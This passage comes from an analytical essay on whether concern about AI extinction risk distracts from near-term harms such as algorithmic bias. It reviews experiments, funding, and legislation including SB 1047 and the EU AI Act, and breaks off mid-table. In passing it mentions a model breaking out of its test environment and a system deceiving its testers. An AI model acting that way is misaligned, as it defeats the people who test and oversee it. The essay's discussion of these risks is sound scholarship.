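The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained instead that thinking about speculative dangers uses up moral concern that people need for real ones. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) is about nanotechnology and schemes to enhance human beings, though one of its examples is about AI.

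If people could ever conquer ageing, Nordmann says, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. This conditional is true and commits nobody to anything. But he says people shorten it to the claim that anyone who doubts anti-ageing research is complicit in murder. A bare possibility in the first half of the sentence becomes, by the second half, an approaching fact that demands action. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional", and it skips the question of whether the "if" is ever likely to come true.

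He contrasts this with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, without skipping ahead to the ethics of life in a flooded world.

His AI example comes from Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that this reverses the burden of proof. Someone who warns about climate change has to produce evidence, he says, but Bostrom asks doubters to prove that intelligent machines won't arrive.

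The last step in Nordmann's argument is that ethical concern is a "scarce resource" which people must not waste on incredible futures. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. Nordmann thought those patients had a better claim on ethicists' time.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that speculation is a red herring. She points out that Nordmann doesn't attribute the argument about murder to anyone. He does quote a milder claim from the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. More importantly, Roache argues that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics.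 She thinks ethicists should ask what would do the most good, and that the answer will sometimes be to prepare for something unlikely but terrible.

Roache is right that asking whether a risk is speculative is the wrong test. But her own test requires at least a rough idea of how likely the terrible outcome is, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has one.

Nordmann's demand that people check the "if" before they act on the "then" still seems fair, but checking it today gives a different answer. He put human-level AI among the incredible futures in 2007, when a reader could easily agree with him. Forecasters now expect it so much sooner that Bostrom's remark about 2050 looks cautious. It is still doubtful whether such systems would escape human control, and Nordmann's complaint does apply to anyone who treats that "if" as settled.

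Seth Lazar, the philosopher who wrote with Howard and Narayanan in 2023, has since defended what he calls anticipatory ethics. This means working out the moral problems of a technology before they arrive, in order to change the technology. He thinks it is especially worth doing when four conditions hold:

- Progress is fast.
- The step from a laboratory discovery to widespread use could be short.
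- The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
- People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he admits the second is contentious. One reason to accept it is that a company can deliver a new model to an enormous number of people through a software update. He thinks AI differs from human cloning on the fourth. Ethicists could advise on whether cloning should go ahead but couldn't do much to shape the result, whereas AI developers can design a system's behaviour.

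Lazar's method also avoids the fault Nordmann complained of, because it is explicitly hypothetical. He asks what hazards would follow if AI agents that could do most office work appeared in today's economy, without predicting that they soon will. One of his answers is that the large platform companies would probably gain even more power over their users.

Lazar's main example comes from near-term ethics itself. Researchers showed that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities, developed ways to reduce the bias, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. Lazar thinks the harm has been smaller than a reader of that research would have feared, and he gives the researchers much of the credit. If he is right, research on biased algorithms helped reduce harm by anticipating it.

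I don't think the example carries over to superintelligence very well. Nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without the research, and the Dutch families got little benefit from it. The researchers could also test real products, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did in 2018 when they measured the errors of face-analysis programs that companies were already selling. This makes a strong case for acting early on a technology that exists, but a weaker one for work on systems nobody has built.

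### Who is harmed and who defines the danger

In her 2016 *New York Times* article, Kate Crawford observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men. She wrote that the biggest threat to them might be an artificial apex predator, but that the threats were already here for people facing marginalisation or bias. In *Nature* that year, she and Ryan Calo asked researchers to study how deployed systems were affecting the communities around them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called fear of the singularity a rich-world preoccupation, also in 2016.

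Jecker and colleagues develop this complaint into a fuller argument, part of which is about who gets to define the danger. They argue that companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate about it, and that the people in the debate come from a small part of the world. A 2019 review found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none came from African or South American countries.

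A definition of existential risk can reflect the values of whoever wrote it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that Bostrom's early account treated a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Many people would be happy to live in a fair and sustainable society that had stopped making major technological progress, but that account would put it in the same category as a nuclear holocaust.

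The rest of the argument is about who bears the harm. Jecker and colleagues worry that concern for the distant future can justify sacrificing the interests of already disadvantaged people. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan asking why anyone would pay for antimalarial nets when there is a robot apocalypse to stop. They also argue that if AI ends humanity, the people who never come to exist have not been wronged.

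That last argument may work against someone who appeals to trillions of unborn people, but it doesn't answer Jacob Coxon's warning, which was about people alive now. Extinction within ten years would kill the families in the Dutch scandal along with the executives, and the families would have had far less say in whether to run the risk. If anything, justice is a reason to take the warning seriously.

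The narrow background of the people who study a risk also doesn't show that the risk is small. The remedy is to bring in other people, who may define the danger differently. Grba's objection, for instance, is a good reason to leave stalled technological progress out of the definition, but everyone in the debate would still count extinction as a catastrophe.

The remaining argument is about fairness. People who lose a benefit or a job because of someone else's AI system are harmed by a technology whose profits mostly go elsewhere. They have a claim to redress however few they are, and even if someone has found a larger problem. Jecker and colleagues ask for no more than this when they conclude that people should take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns.

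### Who gains from talk of extinction

Timnit Gebru thinks that talk of extinction serves AI companies. In her interview with Democracy Now! in October 2026, she said that their leaders market faulty, unreliable systems as all-knowing and superintelligent, while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that President Trump and leading technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards two days before the interview. Gil Duran also questions the motives behind the apocalyptic story. Introducing his own interview with Gebru, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether it is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

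Her best illustration, from a *WIRED* interview that Moskovitz (2026) excerpted on Mastodon, is a bridge collapse. A bridge can't decide to collapse, and when one falls, people ask who built it to be so flimsy. Nobody analyses whether the bridge was ethical or sentient. She thinks people who say that a model "went rogue" likewise draw attention away from the company that built it.

This is a fair warning about language, but the comparison has a limit. Investigators examine the steel of a collapsed bridge to find out what the builder did wrong. Studying why a model broke out of its test environment can serve the same purpose, and it doesn't excuse the company.

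A 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk tested the claim that companies spread fear of extinction because it helps them. The bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them if they didn't. Its sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed that statement, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After the legislature amended it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Swoboda and colleagues note that the possible burden on the state's AI companies was among his concerns.

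The case is strong evidence against the idea that companies talk about extinction to get laws that suit them. It is much weaker evidence against Gebru's claim that companies want to regulate themselves, because she would more or less expect a company to sign a statement about extinction and then oppose a law about it.

But the same case shows that people who fear extinction can want what Gebru wants, and that talk of extinction does not have to shift responsibility from the company to the machine. The California bill's sponsors included some of the people most worried about extinction, and they were trying to make builders answer in court for their products.

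Swoboda and colleagues have two further doubts about the theory. First, industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, so it would be odd for AI companies to profit by exaggerating theirs. Second, in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. This counts against the view that the company wants everyone to be afraid, but it doesn't refute it, because a company might like vague talk of godlike machines and still want to keep specific evidence of danger from the authorities.

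Even a complete account of the companies' motives would not show that the danger is unreal. An umbrella seller profits from a forecast of rain, but the forecast may still be right. Gebru's argument is a strong reason to enforce existing laws now and to distrust voluntary standards. To dismiss the risk, she also needs her separate claim that the warnings are overblown.

### Would ordinary caution be enough?

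Marcus's case raised the idea that guarding against ordinary human failings might be enough. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. They have good reason to reduce these frailties anyway.
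5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Conclusion: there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Frailty here includes the failings of organisations, such as a regulator that favours the industry it oversees.

The first premise is doubtful because a disaster might not require anyone to behave badly. Several research groups, each working sensibly and unaware of the others, could publish results that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty, but then almost any technological accident would count as a result of frailty, and the advice to reduce it would be too general to act on. As noted earlier, making the advice specific would require some study of these scenarios, which the fifth premise holds to be unnecessary.

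The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because something can be necessary for a disaster and still be very hard to remove. Fire needs oxygen, but people don't make houses safe by removing the oxygen. Human fallibility may be similar. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. That is a reason to doubt that people will spot the relevant mistakes in time.

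Lazar and colleagues have a related view that avoids most of these problems. They argue that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do much earlier. They also think the greatest dangers of technology have historically come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. So they are wary of industry leaders who want to profit from bringing people fire "and be trusted as the firefighters".

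The case for putting near-term harms first requires only that catastrophes involving human failings are likely to come before others, not that every catastrophe involves them. If a terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon before any AI would make one for its own purposes, then controls on dangerous biological materials are urgent on either view. But these controls don't address a system that deceives its testers, which is a problem even if everyone around it is honest and careful.

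Lazar and colleagues also put a dilemma to the people who signed the extinction statement. If the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If they thought the danger was a long way off, more urgent problems should come first. In 2023 it was reasonable to assume that most of them held the second view. By 2026 some people inside the companies, Coxon among them, thought the danger was close and had begun to act accordingly. The dilemma still applies to executives who call the danger imminent and carry on as before.

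The most persuasive argument in their article is that there is little reason to trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the ones it already has. A regulator that has never made a company fix a biased lending program is unlikely to succeed on its first attempt with a far more capable system. So even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to want near-term harms dealt with first.

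### Priority or dismissal

Most of these arguments support only giving near-term harms priority. Poor evidence about extinction, what is owed to people whom AI is already harming, and the need for institutions to practise are reasons to give near-term harms the larger share of money and effort. None of them implies that long-run risk should get nothing, and most people who make these arguments don't say that it should. Lazar and colleagues, for instance, want the conversation to include possible extreme risks without being dominated by them.

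Two of the arguments would justify dismissal if they were sound. Nordmann's would if advanced AI were still an incredible future, since by his standard incredible futures don't deserve anyone's concern. The argument from human frailty would show that separate work on takeover scenarios is unnecessary if its fifth premise were true, although its defenders would also have to support a great deal of work on human recklessness. Gebru's argument can't support dismissal by itself, because a danger may be real whatever a company's motives for talking about it.

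## Does attention to one concern reduce attention to the other?

Critics of extinction talk say that it takes attention and resources away from near-term harms. The complacency charge depends on the opposite effect, that hearing near-term harms described as the real problem makes people less concerned about long-run risk or less inclined to act on it. Either effect could exist without the other, and analysing the wording of an editorial can't show whether either exists.

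Researchers have tested the distraction claim much more than its reverse. But most of their evidence comes from surveys of individuals, whereas the complaint is usually about newspapers, funders and legislators.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards.

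Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about near-term harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, near-term harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed how probable an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. They used all three measures in Study 3.

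The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines would also lower ratings of near-term harms. They had these effects:

| Rating of near-term harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
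| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjusted values are stricter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough for a few to look significant by chance.

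Six of the seven effects are increases, and only the increase in Study 1 clearly meets the stricter standard. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, was significant before the adjustment and narrowly missed the threshold after it. This fall might reflect distraction, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased loan decision less serious by comparison without thinking it any less likely.

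The fall did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as Study 2's but not a small one.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful when she told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went much further and took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

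Experiments in which people read five headlines once are not enough to conclude that attention to one concern doesn't reduce attention to the other. Distraction could build up over months of news coverage. The experiments also measured individual opinions, so they don't show what happens to institutions, funding and regulation. For example, a newspaper might not commission an investigation, or legislators might not draft a bill.

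Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could rate every one ten out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures as well, which come closer to requiring a choice, but in their article they test the distraction claim only on the three ratings.

Still, the experiments count heavily against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing near-term harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also found that people who fear AI may become uncontrollable tend to worry more about misinformation. This is only a correlation, and it may just mean that anxious people worry more in general.

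### Headlines about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi could also have tested whether reading about near-term harms lowers concern about existential risk, because one of their groups read only about near-term harms. Their chart of Study 3 shows how all four groups rated existential risk, but the article reports regression results only for the existential headlines. It therefore gives no estimate of this effect, though someone could calculate one from the public data.

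Even that estimate would test only part of the complacency charge. The charge is about dismissing extinction as a fantasy, which an article about a biased algorithm need not do. A proper experiment would give three groups the same article about, say, the Dutch benefits scandal. The first group would read only the article, the second would also read that talk of extinction is a distraction from actual risks, and the third would also read that research on controlling advanced systems should continue. The researchers would then ask everyone how much needs to be done before AI overtakes people. If the second group answered "not much" more often than the other two, that would be evidence for the charge, which is currently lacking.

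The closest evidence on this question is a small study of experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, gave each expert one of four short passages to read, and asked again. One passage was Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about alignment. Another was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. None of the passages had a clear effect on the experts' answers. But with fewer than thirty people per passage, Field could have detected only a large effect, and nine in ten of the people invited did not reply.

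Field's initial questions are more informative. Of the experts, 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. These experts may have had catastrophic misuse of simpler systems in mind, but they didn't conclude that nothing needs doing because human-level AI is far away. The complacency charge depends on the public drawing that conclusion. The public may be more likely to do so than the experts, but nobody has shown that.

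There is some evidence for a more basic mechanism, in which attention itself changes how serious a risk seems. CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments on environmental dangers by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues. They found that directing people's attention to a risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing, while a risk people weren't attending to seemed less dangerous. If people respond to AI risks the same way, an article that leaves out long-run risk could lower concern about it without implying anything about it. An article about extinction that leaves out bias should then lower concern about bias, but Hoes and Gilardi looked for this effect and did not consistently find it.

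### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have debated a similar question for longer. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new worry reduces their concern about older ones. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, list several studies that support her, including two in which concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the economic crisis that began in 2008.

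The COVID-19 pandemic was a clearer test, because it gave almost everyone the same new worry at once. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020 and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% as the virus spread. It recovered briefly in autumn 2020, during record wildfires.

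Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, found a similar fall on British Twitter. The share of tweets from known UK locations containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. The team also surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to themselves and their families, the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55% named climate change and 33% named COVID-19.

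Weber herself took part in a larger test by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023). *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* compared the United States, Italy and China and found that as worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but they saw little sign of a finite pool of worry.

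Błaszczyk and Dyczek then studied people in much greater danger, using a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023, in the second year of the full-scale Russian invasion. People who said the war had completely changed their lives had 2.35 times the odds of being highly rather than slightly worried about climate change, compared with people whom the war had affected least. The finite pool hypothesis predicts the opposite. But the survey took place once, with no figures from before the war, and the worry it measured was about bad weather in the next three years, which people whose homes have lost power in winter have obvious reasons to worry about.

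Some recent evidence points the other way. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also report an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. So a person may stay just as worried about a problem but become less willing to have the government spend money on it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of the British public's pool of worry by 2020, whereas extinction from AI was far less familiar before September 2026. But bias and extinction are both dangers of the same technology, so a frightening story about one may remind people of the other, while a virus doesn't remind them of carbon emissions.

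If AI follows the climate pattern, Hoes and Gilardi looked for crowding out where it was least likely to appear. They asked what people thought, whereas the pandemic mainly changed what people shared and talked about. Newspapers have limited front-page space, so coverage of one concern can displace coverage of another even if readers can worry about both.

### Which warnings move people

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that talking about extinction doesn't work. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, tested this idea with two partner organisations in October 2025. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed each of 1,063 Americans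 fifteen different combinations of four messages. For each combination, they asked which message would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and which least likely.

Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Search data also suggested that it drew less public interest than nearer harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Searches rose only in August 2025, when news outlets were reporting the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

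These results make it hard to believe that extinction talk had taken over the public's attention by late 2025, but they don't show whether reading about extinction made anybody care less about jobs. The method forces people to choose, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. It also records what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do. The test took place eleven months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the public's answers may have changed since.

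Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about jobs and children will produce rules that also protect against catastrophe, though they warn that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots. Their advice poses a problem for both accounts of attention. If they are right, campaigners who care most about extinction should spend their time talking about near-term harms, and emphasising those harms could help reduce long-run risk.

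### The distraction argument in premises

None of this evidence covers companies or governments, which are what most critics have in mind. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
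   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think ChatGPT accounts for both the funding and the alarm, which is convincing for 2023 but less so for the years before. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of worries about dangerous AI. Their founders argued that people who took the danger seriously should be among those building the technology. Talk of existential risk therefore probably helped to create two of the companies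 that its critics now complain about. It may have increased near-term harm that way, but that is different from distracting people from the harm.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that technology executives are prominent in the debate and that their calls for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But they attribute this prominence to the money and power large companies already have. Academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement, and many of them want more regulation.

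Swoboda and colleagues see little evidence that the way companies frame AI risk distracts from present harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in February 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. However, one company's reaction to an embarrassing story is weak evidence about the industry. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a company could cause some distraction by talking abstractly about future systems while playing down present harms, but they think this would be risky because frightened voters tend to want regulation sooner.

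**Legislation.** They point out that Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. They could have added that a president can revoke an executive order, as Donald Trump did with this one on his first day back in office.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise. More investment, for example, could pay for work on both kinds of problem, and concern about existential risk can draw attention to other dangers. But they allow for some trade-offs, since a company with one budget has to choose what to fund. A developer worried about present harms might spend heavily on removing biased and toxic text from the training data, while one worried about existential risk might think this useless.

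They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so a sceptic may want to check their reasoning. The reasoning holds up fairly well, though it doesn't show that distraction never happens. In most cases they show that the critics haven't established causation and that another explanation fits at least as well.

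### Following the money

Swoboda and colleagues rely in several places on evidence that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected in 2023. He looked at policy, internet searches, social media and grants in the months after the extinction statement, and drew a comparison with environmentalism.

The policy evidence was mixed. Biden's order covered many near-term harms, but at the Bletchley Park summit three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The organisers defended this by saying other international bodies and national governments were better placed to address bias and misinformation.

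The search data gave little support to the distraction claim. Interest in AI ethics organisations and their best-known advocates mostly held steady or rose. Grunewald used a simple statistical model to separate the influence of extinction talk from that of general interest in AI. A large rise in searches about existential risk went with a moderate fall in searches about copyright and a moderate rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. He admitted that the model left out other likely causes. On Twitter, several critics of extinction talk gained followers faster than before, perhaps because journalists wanted somebody to argue the other side.

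Critics' organisations didn't lose their grants either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

The environmental comparison is the weakest of the five. Concern about climate change has not obviously stopped rich countries from cleaning up their air, but many of them had started before they worried about the climate.

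Grunewald thought this evidence gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim, though no single part was conclusive. His data covered only a few months, and a foundation can take longer than that to change what it funds. Two years later there was still no sign of a collapse in funding. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched the Humanity AI initiative and committed $500 million over five years to keeping AI in the service of people and communities.

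These totals can't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had raised the risk of extinction. They are also consistent with the report by Bristow and colleagues that researchers who documented algorithmic harms had struggled for funding, because a field can be short of money without having lost any to a competing field.

A better reason to doubt that the two fields compete for the same donations is that much of the money for AI safety has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It chose the subject because it was looking for neglected ways to prevent catastrophes. If its staff had never heard of superintelligence, they would more likely have spent the money on pandemics or malaria than on auditing hiring software. But a government ministry that funds "AI research" or "AI safety" often has a single sum to divide between the two fields.

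### Public bodies and laws

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of a public body dropping work on a near-term harm. The government set it up in November 2023 to test advanced models, and its early plans included effects on society, such as bias, alongside misuse and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse.

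This decision supports the fear of crowding out, since a public body with limited staff chose to work on other dangers instead of bias. But it is much harder to blame talk of extinction for that choice. The government removed the word "safety" from the body's name at the same time, and the crimes that the new team was to study included fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, two of the near-term harms that Philip Ball wants legislators to deal with. The announcement also came three days after Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on inclusive AI in Paris. A wish to please the new US administration, which was hostile to work on bias, would explain the change at least as well as talk of extinction would.

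California's record, however, suggests that attention to catastrophic risk does not reduce attention to near-term harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, objecting partly that it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller, specialised ones that might be just as harmful. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Within weeks he also signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

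So one legislature passed laws on both kinds of danger in the same session. Bills of both kinds also failed. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Business groups had opposed that bill, as AI companies had opposed SB 1047. In California, at least, industry opposition seems to have hindered both kinds of law more than they hindered each other, though we can't tell from the record how many bills on bias went unwritten for lack of time.

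The European Union provides the best evidence that legislators can take up one concern without dropping the other. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, banned a few uses of AI and imposed strict duties on others, including credit scoring, recruitment and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Companies that make the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which under the accompanying code of practice include loss of control. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament during the negotiations. The rules on credit scoring and recruitment stayed in the Act.

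A law can address both concerns while officials put more effort into enforcing one part of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, which contain most of its protection against biased decisions, but proposed no similar delay to the main duties on the most powerful models. It cited late technical standards and the burden on business. Whatever its motives, someone who lost a job because of a faulty screening program would have waited longer for protection. To connect the delay with talk of extinction, a critic would need evidence that officials had moved staff or time from the high-risk rules to the duties on powerful models.

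### Do the two fields work together?

Researchers' time is also limited, and the two fields could waste a good deal of it by ignoring each other's work. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation by mapping co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language technology between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Most of the contact would disappear if a few well-connected people stopped working across the divide.

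Research on near-term harms and research on existential risk can be separate without competing for attention. Cardiologists seldom write papers with dermatologists, but this doesn't mean that heart research takes attention away from skin research. The separation does mean that a safety researcher may not know how auditors found bias in a hiring program, even if the same method would help to find deception in a more capable model.

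People seem to cross the divide between near-term harms and existential risk more easily when they are only talking. *From paperclips to bombs* traced discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about superintelligence, and found that it moved towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT came out. Most authors there wrote about the whole range of dangers rather than splitting into camps. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey, sent to more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that existential threat is not what worries the wider profession most.

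## Can preparation wait until advanced AI is close?

Andrew Ng compared fear of dangerous AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. The comparison makes anyone who works on the problem now look absurdly early, but it allows that the danger could arise one day, just as Mars could one day be overpopulated. It therefore appeals to readers who would never call the risk a fantasy.

Stuart Russell answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from the book, he argues that the right time to start on a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to look for a way to deflect it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

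Russell also thinks Ng's comparison misdescribes what people are doing. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, but companies and governments were already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. Russell compares this to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

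That second reply has grown stronger since 2019. The asteroid is a less exact comparison, because the astronomers in the story know the year of impact. Real astronomers can be nearly as precise. In early 2025 they gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and within weeks further measurements had almost ruled that out. No similar measurement can show when superintelligence will arrive. Without a date, people will struggle to justify the worldwide emergency project that Russell imagines, but they also can't tell how long it is safe to wait.

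### Warning and lead time

Waiting is safe only if a reliable warning would leave enough time to develop a safeguard and put it in force before the danger arrives. If that takes five years, a warning four years ahead is too late. A warning six years ahead is also too late if it takes two years to convince anyone, because only four years remain.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives within five years and a 25% chance that it arrives within ten. If a government starts today on a safeguard that takes five years to build, it has a 10% chance of being too late. If it waits five years to start, that chance rises to 25%, so the delay adds 15 percentage points. Now suppose that in two thirds of those additional cases a clear warning would come at least five years ahead, and the government would act on it at once. Then the delay adds only 5 points. The case for waiting therefore depends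 heavily on how early and clear the warning would be, as well as on the stakes and the cost of the safeguard.

Starting today does not reduce the original 10%. If the danger is three years away, a safeguard that takes five years to build will come too late even if work starts now. Only a quicker measure can help, such as a legal power to order a company to switch off a model. People who expect superintelligence very soon therefore have less reason than they might think to begin slow projects.

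### How long a safeguard takes

The European Union's AI Act is a real example of lead time in regulation. The dates below are from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
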